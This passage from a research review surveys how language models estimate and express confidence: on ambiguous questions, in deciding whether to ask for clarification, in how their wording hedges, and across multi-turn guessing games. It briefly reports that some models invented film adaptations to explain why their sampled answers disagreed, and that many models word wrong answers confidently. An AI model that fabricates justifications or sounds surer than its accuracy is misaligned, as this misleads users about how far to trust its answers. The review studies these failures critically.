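Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions. They used labels from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had found more than half of those questions ambiguous. For each reading of an ambiguous question, the annotators had written a more specific question and its answer. Cole and colleagues ran one test on clear questions only and another on a mixture in which 53% were ambiguous.

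To account for the different readings of an ambiguous question, the researchers had the model choose a reading before answering. Their prompt contained worked examples in which an ambiguous question was followed by a more specific version and then the answer. If asked "Where does the new fallout game take place?", the model should first write "Where does the fallout 76 game take place?" and then "Appalachia". Repeated samples can differ in both the reading and the answer, so counting how often each final answer appears estimates the model's total probability for that answer across readings.

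They measured sample agreement as the share of ten samples that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. They also tried *sampling diversity*, which is 1 minus the ratio of different answers to samples. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.712 on the clear questions, and they left it out of the second test. The last column of the table gives the largest share of questions the model could answer while getting at least 80% of its answers right.

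| Questions | Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Sequence probability | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44% |
| Clear | Sample agreement | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45% |
| Clear | Sampling diversity | 0.814 | 0.152 | 45% |
| Mixture | Sequence probability | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17% |
| Mixture | Sample agreement | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26% |
| Mixture | Sampling diversity | 0.767 | 0.114 | 16% |

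Sequence probability ranked answers slightly better than sample agreement on clear questions but much worse on the mixture. The difference in coverage was even larger for an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, which could answer 53% of the mixture at 80% accuracy using sample agreement and 27% using sequence probability.

Part of this decline may come from the method. The model sometimes writes out an interpretation of the question before it answers, and Cole and colleagues note that this extra text makes sequence probability harder to use. Sequence probability also leaves out every other interpretation that leads to the same answer, just as it leaves out paraphrases.

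The figures in the table count an answer as correct if it fits any annotated reading. Under a stricter rule, the answer had to fit the annotated reading closest to the one the model had written. Accuracy on the mixture fell from 44.8% to 41.9%, and sample agreement still had the best AUROC. But this rule tests whether the model answered its own version of the question, which may not be the user's. A model that always chose the 1967 film and answered "Holloway" would pass even when the user meant the 2016 film.

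Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, came closer to the user's situation by randomly choosing one annotated reading as the one the user meant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fitted at least one reading 75.6% of the time, but fitted the chosen reading only 59.1% of the time. If its confidence were calibrated by counting an answer to any reading as correct, it would be 16.5 points too high on average when only the chosen reading counted. The gap is probably smaller for real users, since they presumably mean the most common reading more often than it would be chosen at random.

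A related weakness of sampling is that it estimates how often the model adopts each reading, which may differ from how often users mean it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, and that their uncertainty scores are lower on such questions than on ones they get wrong. If a model always read the snake question as being about the 1967 film, sample agreement for "Holloway" would be about 0.95, even if 40% of users meant the other film.

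### Detecting ambiguity

A system that could detect ambiguity would be able to identify when uncertainty scores are unreliable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to these scores improves error prediction, even on clear questions. But Cole and colleagues' best ambiguity detector was right only 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

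The labels are part of the problem, because almost any question is ambiguous to someone. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants a country, but a fan who lives in that country may want the cities. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) found that another dataset, ClariQ, labels "Find condos in Florida" ambiguous but "Tell me about hotels in New York" clear. They therefore used three datasets that supply a text with each question. ASQA builds on AmbigQA, PACIFIC contains conversations about financial reports, and Abg-CoQA has conversations about short passages.

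One method prompts a model ten times to list every plausible answer and counts how often each answer appears. Several frequent answers suggest an ambiguous question, while many rare ones suggest that the model is guessing. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, learns to distinguish these patterns by training on reshuffled versions of six labelled examples.

With Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, the method detected ambiguity with an accuracy of 64.6% on ASQA, 61.6% on PACIFIC and 70.8% on Abg-CoQA. Asking the model directly whether a question needed clarification was 47% to 54% accurate, about the same as guessing. Most of the gain on ASQA and PACIFIC came from using the listed answers at all, since a simple entropy threshold scored 61.6% and 59.9%. A classifier trained on the full datasets, with thousands of labelled examples, reached 73% to 75% and would be a fairer standard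 for what is possible.

Shi and colleagues also used the detector to correct confidence, multiplying each answer's share of the listed answers by the estimated probability that the question was clear. Compared with ordinary sample agreement, this lowered ECE from 0.281 to 0.102 on ASQA and from 0.252 to 0.168 on Abg-CoQA, but hardly changed it on PACIFIC.

The comparison favours the new method because correctly flagging an ambiguous question counted as a success, and the single-answer methods could not flag one. On ASQA this helped raise measured accuracy from 25.5% to 61.3%, and higher accuracy by itself reduces overconfidence. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.240 to 0.239, and always reporting a confidence of 0.613 would have scored slightly better, at 0.237. The detector therefore brought average confidence closer to accuracy, but there is little evidence that it made individual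 confidences more informative.

### Readings supplied by earlier turns

In conversation, earlier turns often make clear what a question means. One question in the PACIFIC dataset is "What is the amount of total sales?", and the accompanying table has totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019. The question is ambiguous on its own but clear if the user has just said they are interested in 2019. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that details in a document can, conversely, make a seemingly precise question ambiguous.

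If h stands for the earlier conversation, the sum becomes

P(answer given question and h) = Σ P(reading given question and h) × P(answer given reading and h)

In the sales example, h changes only the probability of each year, because the model can read any of the three totals from the table equally well. A conversation can therefore mislead the model about which year the user means. Suppose a user's last two questions were about 2018, so the model gives that year a probability of 0.95 and answers "$1,202.9 million". If only 70% of users at this point still mean 2018, and the rest have moved on to the latest year, the model is overconfident by 25 points even though it read the table correctly.

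### Answer, cover each reading, or ask

The model can answer the likeliest reading, give an answer for each reading, or ask the user which one they mean. Berant and colleagues compare these options by subtracting costs from accuracy:

value = accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words

Suppose that in the snake example the penalty is 0.10 for a clarifying question and 0.01 for each extra word, and that naming both actors with their films takes 12 extra words.

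| Reply | Chance that the user gets the right answer | Extra cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Both actors, with their films | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| "Which film do you mean?", then the answer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Asking which reading the user meant is slightly better here than answering both. On a large screen, where extra words are less of a burden, giving both answers would be better. A driver listening to the reply might prefer to be asked.

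The choice between asking and answering directly has a simple threshold. Let r be the probability of the likeliest reading, and let a be the chance that the model answers correctly once it knows the reading. Asking raises the chance of success from ra to a, so it is worthwhile if

a(1 − r) > cost of asking, or r < 1 − cost / a.

With a penalty of 0.10 for asking and a = 0.95, the model should ask if the most likely reading has a probability below about 0.89. If a is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.80, because clarifying the question helps less when the model may still answer incorrectly.

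*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same principle to a choice among many possible questions. The assistant estimates how much each question would improve the result, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and asks the best one only if the difference is positive. Asking until the user's meaning is certain can be wasteful. For example, if the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, the assistant would not need to ask which film the user meant.

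Users can also correct an assistant after it answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when corrections take little effort, asking first often has no advantage. If a correction takes as much effort as answering a clarifying question, answering "Holloway" first requires an average effort of 0.04, since only 40% of users need to correct it, while asking first requires 0.10 from everyone. But users can only correct a misreading they notice. A user who meant a different version would notice it in "In the 1967 film, it was Sterling Holloway" but not in the name alone. Baan and colleagues found that instructing models to be brief often removed these clues.

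Tang and colleagues base the decision on how many valid answers the model can supply. It should abstain if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask if it has several. A model that can supply only the 1967 cast would therefore answer "Holloway" without asking. That makes sense if wrong answers carry no penalty, since the model can't help users who meant the other film anyway. If a wrong answer loses a point, however, answering directly scores 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 on average. Asking first scores 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.54, minus the penalty for asking, because the model can abstain if the user means the 2016 film. So asking can be better even when the model can supply only one of the answers, provided it detects the other reading.

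### Whether models ask when they should

Baan and colleagues found that six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of AmbigQA questions by default, although 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) argues that models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it. The study tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 75.5% of the ambiguous ones, but when asked to answer them, it requested clarification only 0.3% of the time. The prompt told it to answer, which may have discouraged it from asking. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, so its recognition was weaker than the 75.5% suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but no more often on ambiguous questions (4.9%) than on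 clear ones (5.4%). When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, its rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%.

The benefit of asking depends on the model. When Baan and colleagues replaced the ambiguous questions with clarified versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, which is a gain of about 16 points on the ambiguous questions alone. Asking about all of them would therefore be worthwhile on average if the penalty for asking were less than 0.16 of the value of a correct answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7% because it usually couldn't answer the clarified question either, so it had more reason to abstain than to ask.

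The researchers then showed each model ten of its own sampled answers and let it choose whether to answer, ask or abstain. The models became more accurate on the questions they answered, but they still had trouble telling ambiguous questions from ones they couldn't answer. Of the questions Gemini chose to clarify, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. Some models invented film adaptations to explain why their samples named different actors.

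More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. On household tasks, an agent that explicitly estimated the value of each question satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

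Telling a model the costs or the rule doesn't reliably help either. Berant and colleagues found that prompted models failed to adjust to stated costs, even when they reasoned about the costs first. Training on simulated conversations with varying costs taught models to adjust, including to costs they had not seen. Tang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and found that stating their rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement.

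Their own method worked better overall. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and answers each question several times. It keeps an answer only if it reliably reaches it again, and the number of answers left determines whether it abstains, answers or asks the user to clarify. The check removes many invented alternatives but, like sample agreement, misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

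## Confidence in the wording of a chatbot's replies

A chatbot seldom attaches a probability to its answers, so users have to judge from the wording how far to trust them. When asked for the capital of Australia, it may reply "It's Canberra" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". *Linguistic confidence* is the certainty that a reply's wording conveys. Even a model with perfectly calibrated token probabilities can mislead its users if it writes every answer in the same assured tone.

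*Linguistic calibration* means that the certainty conveyed by a chatbot's wording matches the accuracy of its answers. If readers take "I think it's" to mean a 70% chance, 70% of the answers that follow this phrase should be correct.

The confidence being tested therefore depends on the reader as well as the model. An evaluator has to grade the answers and find out how sure each reply sounds to readers.

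### BlenderBot's answers to trivia questions

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large study of this problem, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They put TriviaQA questions, without the accompanying documents, to BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit discussions. For the final test, three people labelled each of 5,000 replies as correct or incorrect and noted whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt, sounded confident or ignored the question.

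Confidence was harder to judge than correctness. On an earlier set of 2,000 replies, all three people agreed about whether a reply was correct 94% of the time, but about how confident the wording was only 44% of the time. Many replies began "I'm not sure, but I do know that", which could count as an admission of ignorance or as mild doubt. BlenderBot's settings probably made this worse, because they required at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know". The researchers treated ignorance and doubt as one category in most of their analysis.

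BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of the questions correctly, yet 29.45% of its replies sounded confident. About 14% of those confident replies were right. For example, it stated flatly that a garron (a small horse) is a type of lizard.

### Rewriting replies to match their chance of being right

Mielke and colleagues then built a system that changes the tone of a reply and tries to keep its content. It works in three steps:

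1. BlenderBot writes its usual reply.
2. A small classifier, the *calibrator*, estimates the probability that the reply is correct. It reads BlenderBot's activations for the question and the reply, and it learned from 50,000 questions with automatically graded replies.
3. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrites the reply. Its input includes the question, the original reply and a *control token*, a marker that sets the tone. The marker calls for a confident tone if the calibrator's estimate is above 0.375, and for a doubtful tone otherwise.

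Another marker tells the rewriting model to keep the same answer. An earlier version of the model, which did not see the original reply, often changed the answer along with the tone. When told to sound confident, it kept 57% of BlenderBot's correct answers correct, compared with 88% for the final version. The earlier version changed the reply about the garron to "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard", followed by an unrelated remark about a French town.

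The table compares the two systems on 3,793 test questions. The numbers marked "about" follow from the published percentages.

| | Original BlenderBot | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident replies that were correct | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Correct confident replies | about 145 | 28 |
| Share of all other replies that were correct | about 1% | about 4% |
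| Accuracy overall | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident replies became nearly three times as likely to be right, but the system achieved this by hardly ever sounding confident. It now hedged about 165 of its roughly 190 correct answers. If a reader takes a confident reply to have a 90% chance of being right and any other reply a 20% chance, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the wording falls from about 0.35 to 0.16. By this measure, the rewriting system is no better calibrated than a chatbot with the same accuracy that hedged every reply, which would score 0.15.

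Discrimination got worse after rewriting, with the AUROC of the wording, treated as a two-level score (confident or not), falling from about 0.77 to 0.57. The original chatbot was highly overconfident, but its confident replies were about ten times as likely to be right as its other replies, partly because many of its doubtful replies contained no real answer. The rewriting system lost most of this information about correctness because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.375 to maximise the accuracy of confident replies, with no penalty for hedging a correct one.

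Stronger models face a similar trade-off. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Hedging those answers would lose less information than withholding them, but many correct answers would still be worded as doubtful.

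The calibrator's ECE of 0.018 is weak evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones, because accuracy was near 5% and a calibrator that gave every reply a probability of 0.05 would have an ECE close to 0. The logarithmic score is a better test. The calibrator's average penalty was 0.165, compared with about 0.193 for constant forecasts, so it had learned something about which answers were right. The control token alone can't explain the result. When the researchers requested a doubtful tone for every reply, the few that still sounded confident were right 22.2% of the time, well below 38.9%.

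The calibrator may have learned mainly which kinds of question BlenderBot tended to get wrong, such as those that begin with "who" or "which", rather than how to detect which answers BlenderBot had learned. BERT, a separate language model, predicted correctness equally well from the words alone, with a penalty of 0.164, and may have learned the same patterns.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

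A paragraph can contain a dozen claims with different degrees of doubt, so one label for its tone isn't enough. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) look instead at the forecasts readers make from the text. A doctor who has read a model's clinical note might give one diagnosis a probability of 0.2 and another 0.8. The model is linguistically calibrated for that doctor if such forecasts are calibrated. This definition allows any wording, including percentages, hedges and lists of alternatives.

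Earlier work had trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a number with each short answer. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, to express doubt throughout a paragraph. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had a larger model merge them into one. If 90% of the samples gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as unlikely. Fine-tuning on these merged paragraphs trained Llama to express in words how much its samples agreed.

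Reinforcement learning then rewarded paragraphs that led to good forecasts:

reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

A paragraph receives a reward of −0.11 if it leads the reader to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and −0.51 if it leads to 0.6. Unlike a logarithmic score for a model's confidence in its own answer, this reward doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, since nonsense gives the reader no reason to favour the correct answer. Small models took the place of human readers during training.

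People then used the paragraphs to answer TriviaQA questions and were told to ignore anything they already knew. Their forecasts had a much lower ECE than forecasts based on paragraphs from a version of Llama trained only to be factually correct, and were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage extended to science and biomedical questions. Simulated readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated with Llama's paragraphs as with GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

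Constant confidence could also have produced a low ECE, so Band and colleagues checked the reliability diagrams. The readers' confidence covered a wide range and stayed close to accuracy throughout. This is stronger evidence than Mielke and colleagues had.

The results have two limits. They show what the text conveys to readers who set aside their own knowledge, but ordinary users combine the text with what they already believe. Training a model to express doubt can also make it vaguer. On biographies, even the version without reinforcement learning made a larger share of correct claims than the model trained for factual accuracy. The researchers attribute this to that version's less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In one biography, the only claim the fully trained model called "certain" was that a Formula One designer had had a "profound impact" on the cars.

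### Whether hedges match the model's internal confidence

A reply can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty, without checking whether the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a reply *faithful* if its wording matches the model's internal confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over the claims in the reply

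*Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on the reply. Internal confidence is a form of sample agreement, the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose 70% of a model's samples name Canberra. The reply "The capital is Canberra" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.70. A hedged reply that readers take to mean 70% would match the internal confidence and have a faithfulness of 1.

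A faithful model is linguistically calibrated only if its internal confidence is calibrated too. For example, a model that is highly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so without hedging, is faithful but wrong.

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on clear factual questions. With ordinary prompts, the models never hedged, even when their sampled answers to a question disagreed. The researchers scored the models with a measure they call cMFG, which averages faithfulness with equal weight on every level of internal confidence. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, while a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Asking the models to hedge when unsure raised scores a little, and the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things.

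A model whose wording ignores its confidence can score above 0.5, the score Yona and colleagues treat as standard for such models. If it worded every claim as a fifty-fifty guess, its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average and it would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study. Part of any gain from prompting may therefore come from adding doubt to every claim. The weak correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is better evidence than the score that the hedges were badly placed.

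*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, on ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with ordinary prompts and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several requests to express uncertainty. The exact wording of the request mattered little. The researchers then had a language model write prompts with instructions for the tested model to reflect on its confidence before answering. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

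Two methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy appeared to damage faithfulness, with scores of 0.10 to 0.29. But the lowest scores must partly reflect confidence levels with few or no answers, because cMFG can't fall below 0.25 if a model's answers cover all confidence levels evenly, however bad the wording. The measurement of decisiveness is also imprecise. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and its ratings of short hedged answers had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings. On the same test, the correlation for the judging method from the 2024 study was only 0.21.

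Fine-tuning may work better than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models on replies whose hedges match how much their own answers vary when they are sampled repeatedly. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly by default. It also reports that, on questions from real Google searches, a fine-tuned model conveyed its confidence better through hedges than other models did through stated numbers.

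Without fine-tuning, hedges in small open models are still a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several kinds of confidence in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the option letters were best calibrated, followed by sample agreement, hedges and stated percentages. On open questions, hedges had an ECE of 0.490 and average token probabilities had one of 0.537. Both errors are too high for the difference to matter much to a user.

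A chatbot's tone can also change for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models explain probabilities less often when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious.

The chatbots the public uses get less attention in these studies. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity, covers several leading ones. The charity asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. One of the report's five criteria is transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. Another is whether a chatbot's answers stay materially the same over time. Repeating questions daily works somewhat like sampling, although a changed answer may also reflect news or an update to the chatbot.

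Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country. Leaving out such a caveat makes a reply sound more certain than it should, even without words like "definitely". Full Fact's criteria don't compare how sure replies sound with how often they are right, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

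### How readers interpret the wording

The same phrase can convey different levels of confidence to different people. Terranova and colleagues showed hedged chatbot answers to native speakers of seven languages, up to ten per language, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that the chatbot might have in each answer. The average range for English was 0.39 to 0.61. The ranges' average width varied from 0.22 in Italian to 0.29 in Hindi, and some people gave ranges that didn't overlap. The true disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers excluded anyone whose ratings of clearly confident or clearly doubtful phrases were far from the expected values.

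Readers interpret the same phrase differently, which limits how well calibrated any wording can be. Suppose answers introduced by "probably" are right 70% of the time, and half of readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 80%. Every reader is then off by 10 points, even though the average reading is correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) handles this variation by giving each phrase in its lexicon a distribution of confidence values instead of one number. However, the ratings behind these distributions come from three small language models, and their ratings may not vary in the same ways as people's.

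Interpretation may also vary with language. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to doubtful ones. But GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the phrases themselves may have differed in strength.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. People read answers with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own probabilities, which the study used to measure its confidence.

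| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, so the default explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Readers were also strongly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers balanced the set across levels of model confidence, which left the two models with accuracies of only 55% and 50%, and readers had no way to know that so many answers were doubtful.

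In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and included phrases describing the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with these phrases, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with only the answer and a confidence phrase.

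Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations. This selection simulates a chatbot with well-chosen hedges, but no participant used such a chatbot. The matching phrases also did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

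Replacing phrases with numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, which could be harmful because it gives the user no reason to check. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

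In a survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure of its health advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw a screenshot of one exchange about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions included a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" together with source icons. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers only slightly higher than that of low-confidence answers (3.77 versus 3.62 on average), even though the two signals should have meant nearly opposite things.

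The effect looks much stronger in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment than in Warren and colleagues', probably because each person in the first judged 40 answers and could compare the phrases. People in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw only one answer. They also had no decision to make, which may have given them less reason to look at the indicator.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness affected their trust more than anything else, and the type of indicator no longer had an effect. The level of confidence still had a small effect. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, and confident errors reduced it the most. Part of this difference may arise because high confidence had already raised people's trust. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, since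 people mind following bad advice more than missing good advice. But a deliberately overcautious indicator is also miscalibrated, and it would lead users to doubt correct answers.

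## Confidence as a conversation adds information

Suppose a user is thinking of one of 200 cities, and a model guesses again after each clue. Assume the remaining cities are always equally likely. The first clue, that the city is in Asia, leaves 50 candidates, so the model's confidence in its guess should be 0.02. The second, that it is inland, leaves ten, and confidence should rise to 0.10. The third, that it is tropical, leaves only Bogor and Chiang Mai, so confidence should be 0.50. The last clue, that it is in Indonesia, leaves only Bogor, and confidence should be 1. A model that reports 0.9 every time is badly overconfident after each of the first three clues, although its last guess is right.

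### Belief states in older dialogue systems

Engineers who built systems for booking restaurants and trains faced this problem before large language models existed. These systems represent the user's goal as slots, such as area, price range and day, and each message may fill or change some of them. After each turn, a *dialogue state tracker* picks the most likely value for every slot. A *belief tracker* instead keeps a probability for every possible value, and these probabilities form the *belief state*. If the user probably said "north" but may have said "south", the belief state includes both, so the system can ask which is correct.

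The probabilities are only useful if they are calibrated. In *Knowing What You Know*, van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues (2020) tried to calibrate them on MultiWOZ 2.1, a set of conversations about such tasks. The best state trackers of the time got the complete goal right on just over 55% of turns, but were fully confident even when they were wrong. The researchers started from a belief tracker that was right on 46.8% of turns. They trained ten copies of it on different samples of the conversations, with training targets slightly below certainty, and averaged the copies' probabilities. Accuracy rose to 48.4%, and the calibration error for the complete goal fell by more than half, whereas temperature scaling more than doubled the error.

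However, their measure of confidence in the complete goal was crude. They used the probability of the least certain slot, which is usually higher than the chance that every slot is right. For example, if five independent slots each have a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.59.

*Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021) describes how to compress such a group of models into one and pass that model's uncertainty to the component that chooses the system's next action. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system keeps probabilities over a list of candidates and favours questions that should greatly reduce their entropy. Both approaches need a list of possible values or candidates, which a model that answers open questions usually lacks, so its confidence must come from a method such as P(True) or sample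 agreement.

### Measuring confidence clue by clue

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested whether methods for estimating a model's confidence meet two requirements during a conversation. Average confidence should match accuracy at every stage, and confidence should rise as useful information arrives.

Because conversations differ in length, they define the stage as the turn's number divided by the total number of turns. The third turn of six and the fourth of eight both count as halfway. Their information-level expected calibration error, *InfoECE*, sorts all the turns into S stages and averages the gaps:

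InfoECE = (1/S) Σ |accₛ − confₛ|, for s from 1 to S

Here accₛ and confₛ are the accuracy and average confidence of the answers in stage s. Unlike ordinary ECE, which groups answers by confidence, InfoECE groups them by how far the conversation has progressed.

For the second demand, *Kendall's τ* compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) / number of pairs

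Confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 over four turns form six pairs. Confidence rises in five and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it never changes. The published figures are averages over conversations.

Two of the four test sets are guessing games in which many answers fit the first clue. The answer is a city in GUESS and can be many kinds of thing, such as a television, in 20Q. Two language models generated each game. One received the secret answer and gave a helpful but not too obvious hint at each turn. The other guessed and indicated whether other answers still fitted. The game ended when the second model guessed correctly and indicated that no other answer fitted. Zhang and colleagues discarded games that never reached this point, which left 223 city games with 1,625 turns and 226 games of 20Q with 1,848 turns.

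The other two sets, GRACE and TrickMe, contain quiz questions that have a single right answer from the start but begin with obscure clues. Sung and colleagues compared models with people on GRACE. Its question about the surname Coltrane begins with an arrangement of Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the album *Giant Steps*. TrickMe's writers chose clues to lead models into confident mistakes.

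The tested models replayed these fixed conversations rather than choosing their own questions. They made a guess at each turn, and the researchers then measured their confidence in it. This allows a fair comparison of methods on identical clues. But each guessing game ended when the guesser succeeded, so a tested model that resembles the guesser will tend to be wrong early and right at the end partly because of how the games were constructed. Also, a system in a live conversation can't know what stage it has reached, because it doesn't know how many turns remain.

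### P(Sufficient)

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Of their 48 InfoECE results, which cover P(True) and stated confidence with and without step-by-step reasoning, 37 were between 40 and 80 points. Three were above 80, all for stated confidence after reasoning, and they look like mistakes. One is 96 points for Llama 70B on GRACE, where 48% of the model's guesses were right, so claiming certainty at every turn would have produced an error of only about 52 points.

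Their own method, *P(Sufficient)*, prompts the model with the clues, its guess, and a question about whether the clues are enough to conclude that the answer is specifically that guess. The confidence is the probability of the option meaning "yes". After the clues "Asia" and "inland", a guess of "Bogor" could be right by luck, but P(Sufficient) should still be low because many other cities fit.

The table shows the results of the larger models on the city game. Llama guessed right on 18.6% of turns and Qwen on 16.1%.

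| Method | Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE | τ | Qwen2.5 72B, InfoECE | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 | 0.17 | 67.0 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 70.2 | 0.18 | 64.6 | 0.79 |
| Sample agreement | 56.9 | 0.03 | 68.9 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 57.6 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

The 5.27 points for Llama 70B were the lowest InfoECE in the study's main comparison. Across the 16 combinations of model and test set, P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in nine and the highest τ in eight. Sample agreement was often better on the quiz questions. For Llama 8B on GRACE, sample agreement had an InfoECE of 10.6, compared with 23.8 for P(Sufficient). Qwen 72B's stated confidence after reasoning shows that a method can meet one of the two demands and fail the other, since it rose quite steadily through the city games but stayed about 65 points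 from accuracy.

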